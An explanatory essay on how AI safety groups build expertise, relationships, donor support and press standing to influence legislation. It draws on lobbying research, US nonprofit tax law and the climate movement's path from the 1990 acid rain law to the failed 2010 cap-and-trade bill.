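# How AI safety groups build organisational and political capital: expertise, relationships, donors and the press, with climate policy as the comparison

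## What organisational and political capital is, and how outside groups help to write laws

AI safety groups are research institutes, charities and campaign organisations that try to limit the harm advanced artificial intelligence could do, from fraud and cyberattacks to the loss of human control over AI systems. Many of them want laws passed. Legislators and their aides cover dozens of subjects and seldom have any training in machine learning, so they rely on outsiders for research, wording for bills, and warnings about who will object. Which outsiders they turn to depends largely on the skill, money and trust a group has built up before a bill is proposed, usually called its organisational and political capital.

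In 2023, the newsletter writer Steve Newman argued for building organisational and political capital early, in Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. He attributed the enormous scale of the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate law of 2022, to decades of work on public opinion. Many of the law's well-designed details, he wrote, came from organisations that had spent years working on climate policy and earning the trust of politicians, staffers, reporters and donors. These organisations were often much older than the policies themselves. Newman concluded that people working on AI safety should start building organisations and relationships at once, before they settle on an agenda.

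Newman names no organisation that wrote any particular provision, so his claim is plausible but still needs evidence. He also concedes that the comparison has weak points. AI risk is harder to measure than warming. Clean energy eventually became cheaper than dirty energy, but he doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. AI may also change much faster than the climate, which is a problem for advice that begins with patience. A commenter on the essay rejects the model altogether, arguing that climate progress came from quiet subsidies and then from markets, and that nearly everything involving visible politics did harm. But somebody had to design those subsidies and get them through a legislature, which is the work Newman has in mind.

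### Capital that takes time to build

Organisational capital is the skilled staff, drafted text (such as bills), research, procedures and steady funding that a group can reuse from one campaign to the next. Political capital is the trust, access and obligations that get a person or group a hearing and let them ask others to take political risks. For example, a group has some political capital if a committee aide returns its calls.

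The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the word "capital" in this wider sense. *The Forms of Capital* (Bourdieu, 1986) defines it as accumulated labour and contrasts a society that runs on it with roulette, where every spin is independent of the last and anyone can win everything in a moment. Besides money, Bourdieu includes cultural capital (knowledge, skill and credentials) and social capital (connections and the obligations that come with them). People can turn money into either, but doing so takes time and effort, and they may lose some of its value.

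Connections are especially slow to build. A favour is available when needed only if both sides have kept up the relationship for a long time, seemingly for its own sake. That time is part of what turns a plain debt into gratitude. Because nobody can enforce gratitude, the effort may bring nothing in return. On this account, a group that first calls a senator's office in the week of a vote is asking for a favour before it has built the relationship that favours depend on.

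Expertise has a different weakness. The people who hold it cannot transfer it as they would money, and they take it with them when they leave. Bourdieu also describes a risk for patrons. An expert's support is valuable partly because the expert looks independent, so a patron who visibly pays for that support may lose the value he paid for. Any cause that relies on a few large donors faces this risk.

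Bourdieu (1991), in *Language and Symbolic Power*, describes political capital as resting on belief. A politician has power because other people believe he has it, so he must work constantly to keep their trust, which is vulnerable to scandal and to old remarks that contradict what he says now. Bourdieu distinguishes capital that belongs to a person from capital that an institution holds and lends to whoever fills a post. A well-liked lobbyist takes her reputation with her when she resigns, whereas officials will probably keep returning calls from an established organisation after its director changes. A young group therefore has good reason to move trust from its founders to the institution. However, Bourdieu argues that as an organisation gains permanent posts, the need to preserve them grows faster than the influence of its declared aims.

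He was writing about politicians and parties, and the concept applies only loosely to nonprofits. *What Is Political Capital?* (2024) criticises him for treating the political field unsystematically and leaving the concept imprecise. In practice, an observer can judge a group's political capital only by whether people take its calls, use its wording and take risks at its request.

### Turning one kind of standing into another

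The sociologist Thomas Medvetz applied Bourdieu's scheme to think tanks, the research organisations that write for policymakers. According to On Think Tanks' summary of his model, they balance academic credentials, political power, media presence and money, without ever fully becoming a university, a lobby or a news agency.

Medvetz's *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, a short brief from 2012, gives examples of think tanks converting one kind of capital into another. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, turned money into expertise by funding and promoting Charles Murray's 1984 book *Losing Ground*, which Medvetz credits with influence on the 1996 welfare reform. The Progressive Policy Institute turned money into political standing when it paid for Bill Clinton, then governor of Arkansas, to travel the country as he rose to national prominence. Expertise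 can also become political influence. Medvetz traces the 2006 Massachusetts health law to the Heritage Foundation, and major parts of President Obama's national reform followed that law. In the other direction, Senator Jim DeMint gave up his seat in 2012 to become president of Heritage, bringing it his name and contacts. Think tanks can also gain media standing by hiring journalists. *Received Wisdom*, a Columbia Journalism Review piece on Medvetz's book about think tanks, notes that the New America Foundation had two editors among its founders and employed prominent journalists.

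A cheaper route for a small group is earned media, which is press attention it gets because reporters find it useful, as opposed to advertising. Suppose a reporter needs someone to explain a draft bill by five o'clock, and the group's analyst does so clearly and is quoted. The next morning a staffer (an employee of a legislator or committee who screens proposals, drafts text and advises on votes) reads the article and invites the analyst to a meeting. A donor may see the same article and offer a grant. If the meeting goes well, the analyst learns where the bill has stalled, which makes her a better source for the next reporter.

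Medvetz is critical of the system he describes. He recounts that after the attacks of September 2001, many think tank experts dropped their earlier topics and began to propose "terrorism studies", in line with what funders wanted. He considers much of the resulting research simplified and some of it pseudo-scientific. UC San Diego quotes his remark to the New York Times that "Everyone in Washington has their own expert". On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014) explains his warning that organisations that need recognition, funding and media attention will find it hard to recommend anything that donors, politicians or the press dislike. So the relationships Newman wants groups to build can also limit what those groups are willing to propose.

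### What each type of organisation may do

US tax and election law divides the work among different legal forms, which is why one cause often runs several organisations side by side.

Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, but the charity may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). A charity that wants a clear ceiling on lobbying can choose the expenditure test. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets the limit at 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year can therefore spend up to $400,000 on lobbying. No more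 than a quarter of that, or $100,000, may go to grassroots lobbying (appeals to the public to press legislators), according to Political Law Briefing (2026). A charity that overspends owes a 25% tax on the excess, and one that does so persistently can lose its tax exemption.

These limits are looser than they seem, because the tax code does not count nonpartisan research as lobbying, nor technical advice that a committee requests in writing. A think tank can therefore do a great deal to shape a law without using any of its lobbying allowance. Private foundations supply much of the money, but under a Treasury regulation that FindLaw reproduces, they may not spend money on lobbying themselves and owe a tax if they do. They can still give a charity general support that they do not earmark for lobbying.

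Advocacy groups that want to lobby openly for bills tend to organise under section 501(c)(4), the tax category for social welfare organisations. Gifts to these groups are not tax-deductible, and the groups generally need not name their donors. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), they may lobby without limit and may campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not their primary activity. Hillier (2026), in *Capitol Hill Climbing*, a newsletter on tech money in Washington, counts lobbying towards a 49.9% ceiling on political activity, but that ceiling concerns election work. An incorporated 501(c)(4) cannot give money directly to a candidate and must set up a political action committee (PAC) to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*. Many causes have both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The Environmental Defense Fund, for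 example, is a charity, and American University's *Inflation Reduction Act Report* describes EDF Action as its 501(c)(4) sister organisation.

A lobbying firm sells access and information to clients, and federal law requires it to register and report them. A 2007 ethics law prohibits most gifts to legislators. According to Hillier, clients pay for knowledge of which members are friendly and which committees matter, and for someone who can give staff a policy brief or a better definition.

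Outside groups can supply staff through fellowship programmes, in which a nonprofit pays an expert to work in a congressional office or agency. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported for Politico that large technology companies were helping to pay for AI staffers in Congress through a science nonprofit. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, Politico traced the legal basis for this to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The same article reports the view of Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, that fellows should not draft legislation or work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. His objection is serious because an office short of technical staff will want fellows to work on exactly those issues.

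Super PACs exist to influence elections. An ordinary PAC may collect up to $5,000 a year from each person and give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. According to Hillier, a super PAC may raise and spend without limit if it discloses its donors, gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them. But when a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public sees the group's name and may never learn who funded the group.

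| Organisation | Lobbying | Elections | Who may fund it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank, 501(c)(3) | Within limits | No campaigning for or against candidates | Individuals, companies, foundations; gifts deductible |
| Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed, if not its primary activity | Individuals, companies, other groups; gifts not deductible, donors mostly private |
| Lobbying firm | Unlimited, with public reports | Not part of its lobbying service | Clients, through fees |
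| Fellowship programme, usually 501(c)(3) | Within limits | No campaigning for or against candidates | Foundations, companies, individuals |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, no coordination with candidates | Individuals, companies, unions, nonprofits; donors public |

### One clause on its way into law

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* makes a proposal that could become a clause in a federal law. AI companies test their best models for dangerous abilities, such as offensive hacking or help with biological weapons, but these abilities can appear without warning, and defenders need time to prepare before they become widely known. The memo recommends that Congress assign and fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, to act as a clearinghouse for information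 about such threats. At this stage, an outside group supplies nearly all of the proposal's content, including the choice of agency.

The group next meets with a staffer, who wants to know whether the problem is real, who will fight the proposal, and whether it belongs to her committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls, so a group that knows only an aide on another committee may get a friendly hearing but no further help. A group that brings these answers gives what political scientists call a legislative subsidy, meaning free research, drafting and political information for a legislator who already shares its aim.

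Someone must then turn the memo's one sentence into legal text, which involves many choices. The text must specify which companies have to report, which AI abilities the rule covers, how soon reports are due, who may read them, and the penalty for not reporting. Most AI safety bills target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and define them by the computing power used in training and sometimes by revenue. A group can offer model legislation, which is complete bill text for legislators to adopt or adapt. An opponent's lobbyist can propose a small change to a definition that exempts much of the industry.

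The legislator's office sends the draft to legislative counsel, the chamber's nonpartisan lawyers, who fit it to existing statutes. These lawyers work for members and committees, so an outside group reaches them only through the office, usually by answering a technical question such as how a company would measure its training compute. A legislator, called the bill's sponsor, then introduces it. In California, "sponsor" can also mean an outside group that formally backs a bill and helps to write it, known as an organisational sponsor.

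In committee, members offer amendments, and changing "shall report" to "may report" is enough to make a required report optional. A group can supply witnesses, counter-amendments and, if it has someone able to do it, an overnight reading of hostile text. Most bills never get past committee. A clause that survives is often added to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes every year, such as the defence authorisation act.

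House and Senate negotiators have to agree on identical wording, and they trade concessions to get there. Industry may accept the reporting duty in return for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state law. States can still set stricter rules if the federal rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. The group tells its allies which concessions they can make without making the clause ineffective, and they must trust the group enough to believe it.

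Before the vote, groups estimate how members will vote and organise calls from constituents, and 501(c)(4)s buy advertisements. The effect on a member depends partly on the issue's salience, which is how much weight voters give it compared with other issues. Large majorities can support a policy in polls while giving it little weight. After a bill passes, the president, or the governor in a state, signs or vetoes it. Groups try to influence that decision with letters, expert endorsements and private appeals from people the president or governor already trusts.

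The signed law leaves much of the detail open. Under federal rulemaking procedure, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule, which may define what counts as a reportable ability. Companies will file long comments. A safety group can file its own, recommend technical staff to the agency, or go to court over a rule that ignores the statute. The clearinghouse also needs money, which Congress normally grants through separate annual spending bills, so its supporters have to defend it to the appropriations committees every year.

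## What studies of lobbying have measured about expertise, access and money

A group that helps get a clause like the clearinghouse into law gives away research, wording and vote counts at almost every step, and usually gets no promise in return. Political scientists struggled for decades to explain this. Some modelled lobbying as an exchange, in which groups trade campaign money for votes. Others modelled it as persuasion, in which lobbyists give undecided legislators information that changes their minds.

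*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that neither trading money for votes nor persuasion explains what lobbyists actually do. Nobody can enforce a trade of money for votes, and the sums are tiny. The median PAC contribution was well under $1,000, and one estimate the paper cites implied that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill for an extra $180. Persuasion doesn't fit either, because lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Think tanks and public-interest groups with no PAC and few members also get plenty of meetings, which is hard to explain if money buys meetings.

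### Free help for an ally

Hall and Deardorff proposed that most lobbying is a legislative subsidy, meaning free help for legislators who already share the group's aim, like the help with the clearinghouse clause. Legislators have to work to make progress on any issue and never have enough staff time, while a lobbyist can specialise in one or two. The help lets legislators do more about the shared aim without anyone having to change their mind.

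Suppose, with invented numbers, that two legislators' offices each have 40 staff hours a week, of which Office A spends 8 on AI and Office B spends 20. A safety group gives each office a finished product that saves 5 hours of AI work, such as material for a speech the legislator had already decided to give. Each office now has the equivalent of 45 hours, and in the model it keeps dividing its effort in the same proportions. AI work in Office A rises by 1 hour, to 9, because the office moves 4 of its own 8 hours to other subjects. In Office B it rises by 2.5 hours, to 22.5.

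In Hall and Deardorff's notation, each donated hour adds A₀/I₀ hours of work on the group's issue, where A₀ is the time the office spent on the issue before it got help and I₀ is its total time. This assumes that an hour of work achieves as much on one subject as on another. The ratio is 0.2 for Office A and 0.5 for Office B. Hall and Deardorff therefore expect lobbyists to favour their strongest allies, who already spend a larger share of their time on the issue.

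But most help is useful only if the office also puts in work. When a lobbyist suggests a good amendment, an aide has to drop something else to develop it with her. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. For a small offer of this kind, each donated hour adds A₀/I₀ + σ(O₀/I₀), where O₀ is the time the office spends on everything else and σ (sigma) measures how readily the legislator gives up progress on one subject for progress on another.

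| Extra AI work per donated hour | Office A (8 of 40 hours on AI) | Office B (20 of 40 hours on AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work, no matching effort | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Help matched by the office, σ = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Help matched by the office, σ = 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Matched help does better in every case, which favours working alongside a staffer over sending her a report. The bottom row complicates the advice to concentrate on the strongest allies, because if legislators switch easily between subjects, an hour of matched help adds more in the office that was doing less. The stronger ally still receives more hours of help at any given rate of matching, so a group with many staff might prefer Office B, while a group with one lobbyist might prefer Office A.

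Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbyists to seek allies who can get more done with the same effort, such as the leaders of the relevant committee. They expect lobbyists to ignore opponents, because a group cannot take staff hours away from an opponent's office, and to spend little time on undecided legislators, who may waste the help. In their account, trying to change a legislator's mind makes sense only when her preference is weak, a public vote is coming and the outcome is in doubt. Even then, a lobbyist may do better to tell an ally which colleagues are wavering and let the ally talk to them.

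Pressure from constituents, by contrast, raises the weight a legislator gives to an issue. Hall and Deardorff give the example of parents who learn from a lung charity's campaign how dirty air affects children with asthma. A legislator who already supports clean air will work harder for it. One who opposes it may not change his vote but will probably become less active, and one in the middle may switch sides.

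The most encouraging prediction for AI safety groups is that a public-interest group with no money or votes to offer can still gain access to sympathetic legislators and get them to do more. Hall and Deardorff cite the political scientist Jeffrey Berry, who found that citizen groups' advantage in Washington is credible research, and that the press treats their reports more favourably than those of companies with a stake in the issue.

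The subsidy theory was built to explain patterns that other researchers had already found, so its fit with those patterns is weak evidence for it. Later researchers have at least found it useful. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, observe that the exchange theory "sits at odds with a large body of evidence" on how lobbying operates, and present the subsidy theory as the alternative. Hall and Miler (2008) extend it to the period after a law passes, arguing that lobbyists also subsidise legislators who challenge the decisions of government agencies. If an agency wrote a weak reporting rule, a safety group could similarly help legislators challenge it.

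When an aide drops other work to take up the subsidy a lobbyist offers, some item far down the office's list gets less attention, and neither the aide nor the legislator may know which. Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbying can make representation less equal even when no legislator does anything corrupt. Groups that can afford analysts get more of a legislator's time, whether they are well-funded safety charities or trade associations.

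### What clients pay for: contacts or knowledge

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, tested whether a lobbyist's personal contacts have value beyond the free expertise she provides. They used reports that US lobbying firms filed between 1998 and 2008 to track the client revenue of former congressional aides who had become lobbyists, measured every six months. When an aide's former boss left Congress, the aide kept her knowledge and experience but lost a connection to someone in power. The researchers compared her revenue with that of lobbyists whose former bosses, in the same party and chamber, were still in office.

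The 233 lobbyists who lost a connection included 88 who had been connected to a senator. When a senator left, revenue fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide. This figure counts the full value of every contract the aide worked on, not the aide's pay. The drop came in the first six months after the senator's departure. Revenue had not been falling beforehand, so a gradual decline shared by senators and their former aides is unlikely to explain it.

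The politician's power seems to explain most of the loss. Lobbyists lost 36% of their revenue when the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% when he sat on Appropriations. They lost 35% when a departing House member sat on Ways and Means, the tax committee. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found no detectable loss when the politician sat on none of the most powerful committees, and the average effect for House members was too small to distinguish from zero.

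Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the same question with data on about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had donated to his campaign, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of her work each year, by value, was on the same issue. Donations are an imperfect sign of a relationship, since only 39% of the 127 lobbyists they checked who had relatives in Congress had donated to those relatives.

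The main test looked at what lobbyists did when a politician they were connected to changed committees. They tended to follow the politician to the new issues, whereas a lobbyist who mostly sells knowledge of health policy should stay with health when a legislator she knows moves to defence. Depending on the statistical controls, connected lobbyists and politicians shared between 17% and 77% more new issues than the average pair did. This happened only when the lobbyist and politician belonged to the same party, and it was more common among lobbyists who were not specialists.

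Politicians mostly deal with lobbyists from their own party, but they cross party lines more often for experts. About 26% of the specialists connected to a politician came from the other party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians want information from people who do not share their bias. This is good news for a technical group that wants to work with both parties.

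Clients, however, paid more for connections than for expertise. Bertrand and colleagues compared the prices on about 190,000 reports from outside lobbying firms. Prices were 3% to 5% higher when the team included a relevant specialist, and 8% to 10% higher when it had a relevant connection. When they estimated the value of individual lobbyists, specialists earned no detectable premium. Specialists also didn't become more valuable when Congress took up their issue, because lobbyists without that specialism began working on it. Safety groups should probably expect the same as AI bills multiply.

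Blanes i Vidal and colleagues conclude that their results favour theories of lobbying based on connections over those based purely on expertise, such as the subsidy model. But connections may also be what makes lobbyists' free expertise usable, since legislators cannot check most of it and need to know whose work they can trust. Bertrand and colleagues quote the Republican congressman John Boehner, who wrote in 2006 that without long-standing personal relationships, members had no way to tell honest lobbyists from the rest.

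These prices may also be a poor guide to nonprofits. They come from lobbying firms that clients hire, and business dominates federal lobbying. A drug company already employs people who understand its drugs, so it may go to an outside firm mainly for contacts. A safety group's own researchers do not appear in the price data, because organisations that lobby for themselves do not report what each lobbyist earns for them. Expertise may be scarcer on a subject that hardly anyone in Congress understands than it was in the industries that made up most of these data, but nobody has yet measured whether that is true of AI.

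### How fast contacts disappear

Staffers leave, and those who stay change subjects. Suppose a group knows 100 congressional staffers and makes no new contacts for three years. If a fifth of them leave each year, 80 remain after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three. The result depends heavily on the rate of departure:

| Assumed share leaving each year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
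|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 51 |
| 30% | 70 | 49 | 34 |

These rates are assumptions for illustration, not measurements of turnover in Congress. The calculation also treats everyone who stays as equally useful. If a tenth of the remaining staffers move to another subject each year, then at the middle rate about 37 of the original 100 are still working on the group's issue after three years. To keep 100 contacts working on its issue, the group would have to replace 28 a year, or more than two a month.

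This average doesn't show how much can depend on one person. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator were still earning about 20% less three years after that senator left office, despite a strong financial incentive to find new contacts. A group that relies mainly on one senator's office for access could lose much of that access in a single election.

Contacts can also fade while both people keep their jobs. Bertrand and colleagues studied lobbyists who had once worked as aides to politicians, pairing each with their former boss. In about 60% of these pairs, the lobbyist had not donated to the politician, and these lobbyists worked on the politician's issues less often than those who had donated. The economists suggest that some of the connections may have lapsed, or that working for a politician does not always lead to a lobbying relationship.

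### What donors get

A group without old contacts may hope to gain access through donations instead. Researchers have trouble measuring whether this works, because donors tend to give to politicians who would have met them anyway. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoided this problem with an experiment. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members from their districts. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but the organisation told only some offices, chosen at random, about the donations.

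In an experiment reported by The Washington Times (2014), an organisation seeking support for a bill asked congressional offices for meetings, describing the visitors as "local campaign donors" in some requests and "local constituents" in others. The visitors did not know they were part of an experiment. Offices that expected donors offered meetings with considerably more senior people. When offices expected ordinary constituents, only 2.4% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to a press report reproduced by Election Law Blog.

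Because the organisation assigned the descriptions at random, the difference cannot come from donors choosing friendlier politicians. This is the strongest evidence in the field that money affects access. In a short summary of their findings, Kalla and Broockman note that the visitors were not large donors and that the offices did not already know them. They infer that large donors would get access even more easily, which is likely, but they did not test this.

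The experiment measured who offered to attend a meeting, not whether legislators voted differently or changed a bill. Hall and Deardorff had suggested that a small donation might signal that a group shares the legislator's aims and so get its call returned, and that the group then uses the call to offer help. On this account, the money buys more effort from legislators who already agree with the group, rather than changing how others vote. Super PAC spending on the scale of the 2026 elections could work quite differently because it can threaten a legislator's seat, which the experiment did not test.

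### Why influence is hard to prove

Getting a meeting, or even getting a clause adopted, does not show that a group changed the outcome. Groups mostly lobby and fund legislators who agree with them, many of whom would have voted the group's way anyway. A correlation between money and votes therefore does not show whether one caused the other. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015) notes that researchers largely agree that most of the available evidence is too weak to show what contributions do.

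Researchers can just as easily underestimate the effect of lobbying. If a group's help leads an ally to draft an amendment or recruit colleagues, the ally's own vote stays the same, so a study of votes will miss the effect. Hall and Deardorff make this point about head counts, the tallies of how legislators plan to vote. If a lobbyist tells an ally that a colleague is wavering and the ally wins her over, her vote will seem unaffected by lobbying because she never met the lobbyist.

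Studies of lobbyists' earnings do not show what lobbying achieves. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients get anything for their money. Clients' willingness to pay suggests that they expect a return, but they could be wrong or paying for reassurance. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a research review by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists measuring lobbying's effect on the policies governments adopt among the main unresolved problems.

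AI safety groups and their donors face the same difficulty when they judge the groups' work. Meeting counts, such as those of the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, are evidence of access. A clause that matches a group's draft is better evidence of influence, but the legislator might have found similar wording elsewhere. A donor would like to know how much the group's help changed what an allied legislator did, and nobody can observe what she would have done without it. The donor can compare successive drafts of the bill, or ask the legislator's staffer why she chose one text over another. The staffer's answer is probably the best evidence available, although she has some reason to flatter a group whose help she still needs.

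## Climate organisations from the 1970s to the failed cap-and-trade bill of 2010

Environmental groups have lobbied Congress for decades longer than AI safety groups, so it is easier to see where their expertise and contacts helped and where these were not enough. In 1990 they helped pass a law that cut acid rain by creating a market in pollution permits. Twenty years later, despite having more money and better contacts, they could not get the Senate to vote on a similar plan for the whole economy.

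### From lawsuits to markets

Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to turn the statutes into rules, which gave lawyers and scientists steady work. Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013) describes how the large environmental groups built professional staffs to write scientific reports for the agency, sue when necessary and lobby congressional aides. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) became two of the most important groups. When the Reagan administration tried to weaken the rules in the 1980s, the groups fought back through allies in Congress and recruited hundreds of thousands of supporters by post.

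EDF added economics and business contacts to this expertise under Fred Krupp, who took over the struggling organisation at 30. In a Wall Street Journal article in November 1986, Krupp argued that environmentalists should stop opposing industry by reflex and use markets to cut pollution. His argument was noticed by advisers to George H. W. Bush, who as president needed a way to keep his campaign promise to fight acid rain, which sulphur dioxide from Midwestern power plants was causing in the Northeast.

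EDF's answer was emissions trading, now usually called cap and trade. The government limits total pollution and issues allowances that add up to the limit, which companies can buy and sell. In a hypothetical example, two power plants each emit 100 tons, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 tons to 120. Plant A can cut a ton for $200 and Plant B for $500. If each must cut 40 tons, the total cost is $28,000. If each instead gets 60 allowances, A can cut 80 tons for $16,000 and sell its 40 spare allowances to B, which cuts nothing. Pollution falls by the same amount for $12,000 less, and both companies are better off at any price between $200 and $500 per allowance.

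The government can also auction the allowances. The cap stays the same, but the public receives money that companies would otherwise keep. This choice became one of the main subjects of bargaining in 2009.

Economists had come up with the general idea. Krupp and Jim Rogers, an electricity executive, promoted it, and the Bush White House pushed for it within the government. Many other environmentalists disliked the plan, but Congress passed it by a wide margin as part of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments. Emissions eventually fell much further than expected, and at a lower cost than expected.

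Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, agree that the market performed well. But they attribute much of its low cost to an unplanned effect of earlier railway deregulation, which made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. The market later collapsed after court decisions and the regulations that followed. They also find it ironic that conservative politicians came to demonise a policy that Republican administrations had introduced.

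### Preparing for a bipartisan climate bill

The 1990 law gave EDF a policy it could reuse and a reputation for winning Republican support. The European Union and states in the US Northeast adopted carbon trading systems. Environmental groups helped persuade pairs of senators from both parties to introduce economy-wide bills, which received 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008. Supporters claimed that at least six absent senators would have backed the 2008 bill, but even 54 votes would have fallen short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority of senators block most bills by refusing to end debate.

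The groups expected business to win over the Republicans they needed. In January 2007, EDF, NRDC and several other environmental organisations joined more than two dozen chief executives in launching the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Members paid $100,000 a year and spent two years negotiating emissions targets, timetables and each industry's share of the allowances. In January 2009, days before Barack Obama took office, they published a detailed blueprint for a law.

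Foundations were meanwhile making their own coordinated plan. Several commissioned *Design to Win*, an August 2007 report that set priorities for climate philanthropy worldwide, including a US cap on carbon emissions. *Design to Win* estimated that donors were giving about $200 million a year to the most important work and asked for $600 million more. Major foundations then committed over $1.1 billion over five years to a new organisation, ClimateWorks, although that sum covered much more than the American bill. Its head, Hal Harvey, had earlier led the Hewlett Foundation's support for an expert commission that recommended national carbon trading in 2004. John Holdren, who was involved in that commission, became Obama's science adviser.

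By early 2009, the climate groups had an agreed text, corporate allies, experienced lobbyists, generous donors and friends in the White House, which is more than almost any outside coalition has at the start of a legislative campaign.

### A win in the House and no vote in the Senate

In June 2009 the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, many of them from states that depended on coal or oil. Eight Republicans voted for it, and the bill would have failed by 211 to 220 if they had voted no.

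Eric Pooley, a journalist, followed the campaign for his book *The Climate War* and later joined EDF. In *Why the climate bill failed*, published on the environmental news site Grist, he called the USCAP partnership the biggest reason the bill passed the House and said it had broken corporate America's veto over climate legislation. But an aide to Representative Markey had told Pooley that the bill would not have passed without the White House, which helped to round up the last votes. The vote was close enough that USCAP and the White House could both have been necessary.

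That summer the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that had begun in February, filled Democratic members' public meetings in their districts. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. Supporters answered with general advertisements about jobs and energy independence. In a poll shortly before the House vote, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

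In a January 2009 paper, Eric Pooley found that press coverage of the 2008 Senate climate bill had let opponents set the terms of the debate about cost (Shorenstein Center, *Eric Pooley*). Years of contact with journalists had evidently given climate groups little control over how the press explained their policy.

Several attempts at a Senate compromise failed. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won a special election in Massachusetts and took away the Democrats' sixtieth vote. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

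The loss of John McCain's support was especially damaging. He had sponsored the 2003 and 2005 bills, and one participant told Skocpol, "We invested a lot in John McCain." By 2007 he was voting against environmental measures more often than his party's leaders were, and in 2010 he faced a primary challenger from the right. The lobbyists in Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' study lost income when the senator they knew left office, but the climate groups lost McCain's support while he was still in the Senate, because helping them had become politically dangerous for him.

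### Skocpol's explanation and the replies

Skocpol argues that the groups had prepared for politics as it was in 1990. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), she told a symposium that USCAP concentrated on making deals in Congress instead of energising its political base, and relied on business to win Republican support.

She also thinks the partnership was lopsided. A company could negotiate the best terms for itself inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the result. EDF and NRDC could not campaign for a stricter bill without breaking up the coalition, so they kept making concessions, for instance on free allowances. When their business partners failed to win over Republican senators, they had no other strategy.

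Skocpol compares this with the campaign for Obama's health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010 after an equally hard fight. The coalition Health Care for America Now (HCAN) had spent about $47 million over two years linking unions and community groups across the country. It wanted a public insurance plan, but it dropped that demand when the plan became impossible and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the reform. The climate campaign had more money. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone spent roughly $80 million to $100 million a year, and Clean Energy Works sent about 200 organisers into 28 states. But Clean Energy Works started only after the House vote, and both groups spent most of their public messaging money on advertising.

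The comparison with HCAN has a serious flaw, which David Roberts pointed out in Grist. HCAN had to keep nervous Democrats behind a bill their party had wanted for decades, and for a short time the Senate had 60 Democrats. It won over no Republican senators. Climate campaigners needed votes from either Republicans or coal-state Democrats, and winning them would have taken a far larger movement than HCAN.

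Pooley argues that the strategy was sound but poorly executed. He writes that the campaigners always wanted public pressure as well, but the opening created by the 2008 election would not last and they had no time to build a movement. He has an obvious interest in defending EDF's approach, but Mike Tidwell, a campaigner who largely agrees with Skocpol, gives some support to his view that conditions were bad for organising. In Grist's *Harvard professor has it right*, Tidwell recalled that the Sierra Club and another group did try. Their efforts mostly failed because people found the bill too complicated and saw nothing in it for themselves, which more organisers could not have fixed without a different bill.

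Other critics blame Senate rules. Soon after the defeat, Roberts argued that the causes were mainly structural (*Is cap-and-trade to blame for the death of the climate bill*, Grist, 2010). He added in 2013 that the bill would have passed without the filibuster, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP's strategy (*What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, Grist).

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain bills with 51 votes instead of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. The climate blogger Joe Romm, writing in Grist, considers the failure to use it the biggest mistake of the campaign. He quotes Pooley's book on a March 2009 meeting at which Reid told Krupp and Rogers that he might use reconciliation, and they talked him out of it. Rogers saw the 60-vote requirement as insurance that the final bill would suit him.

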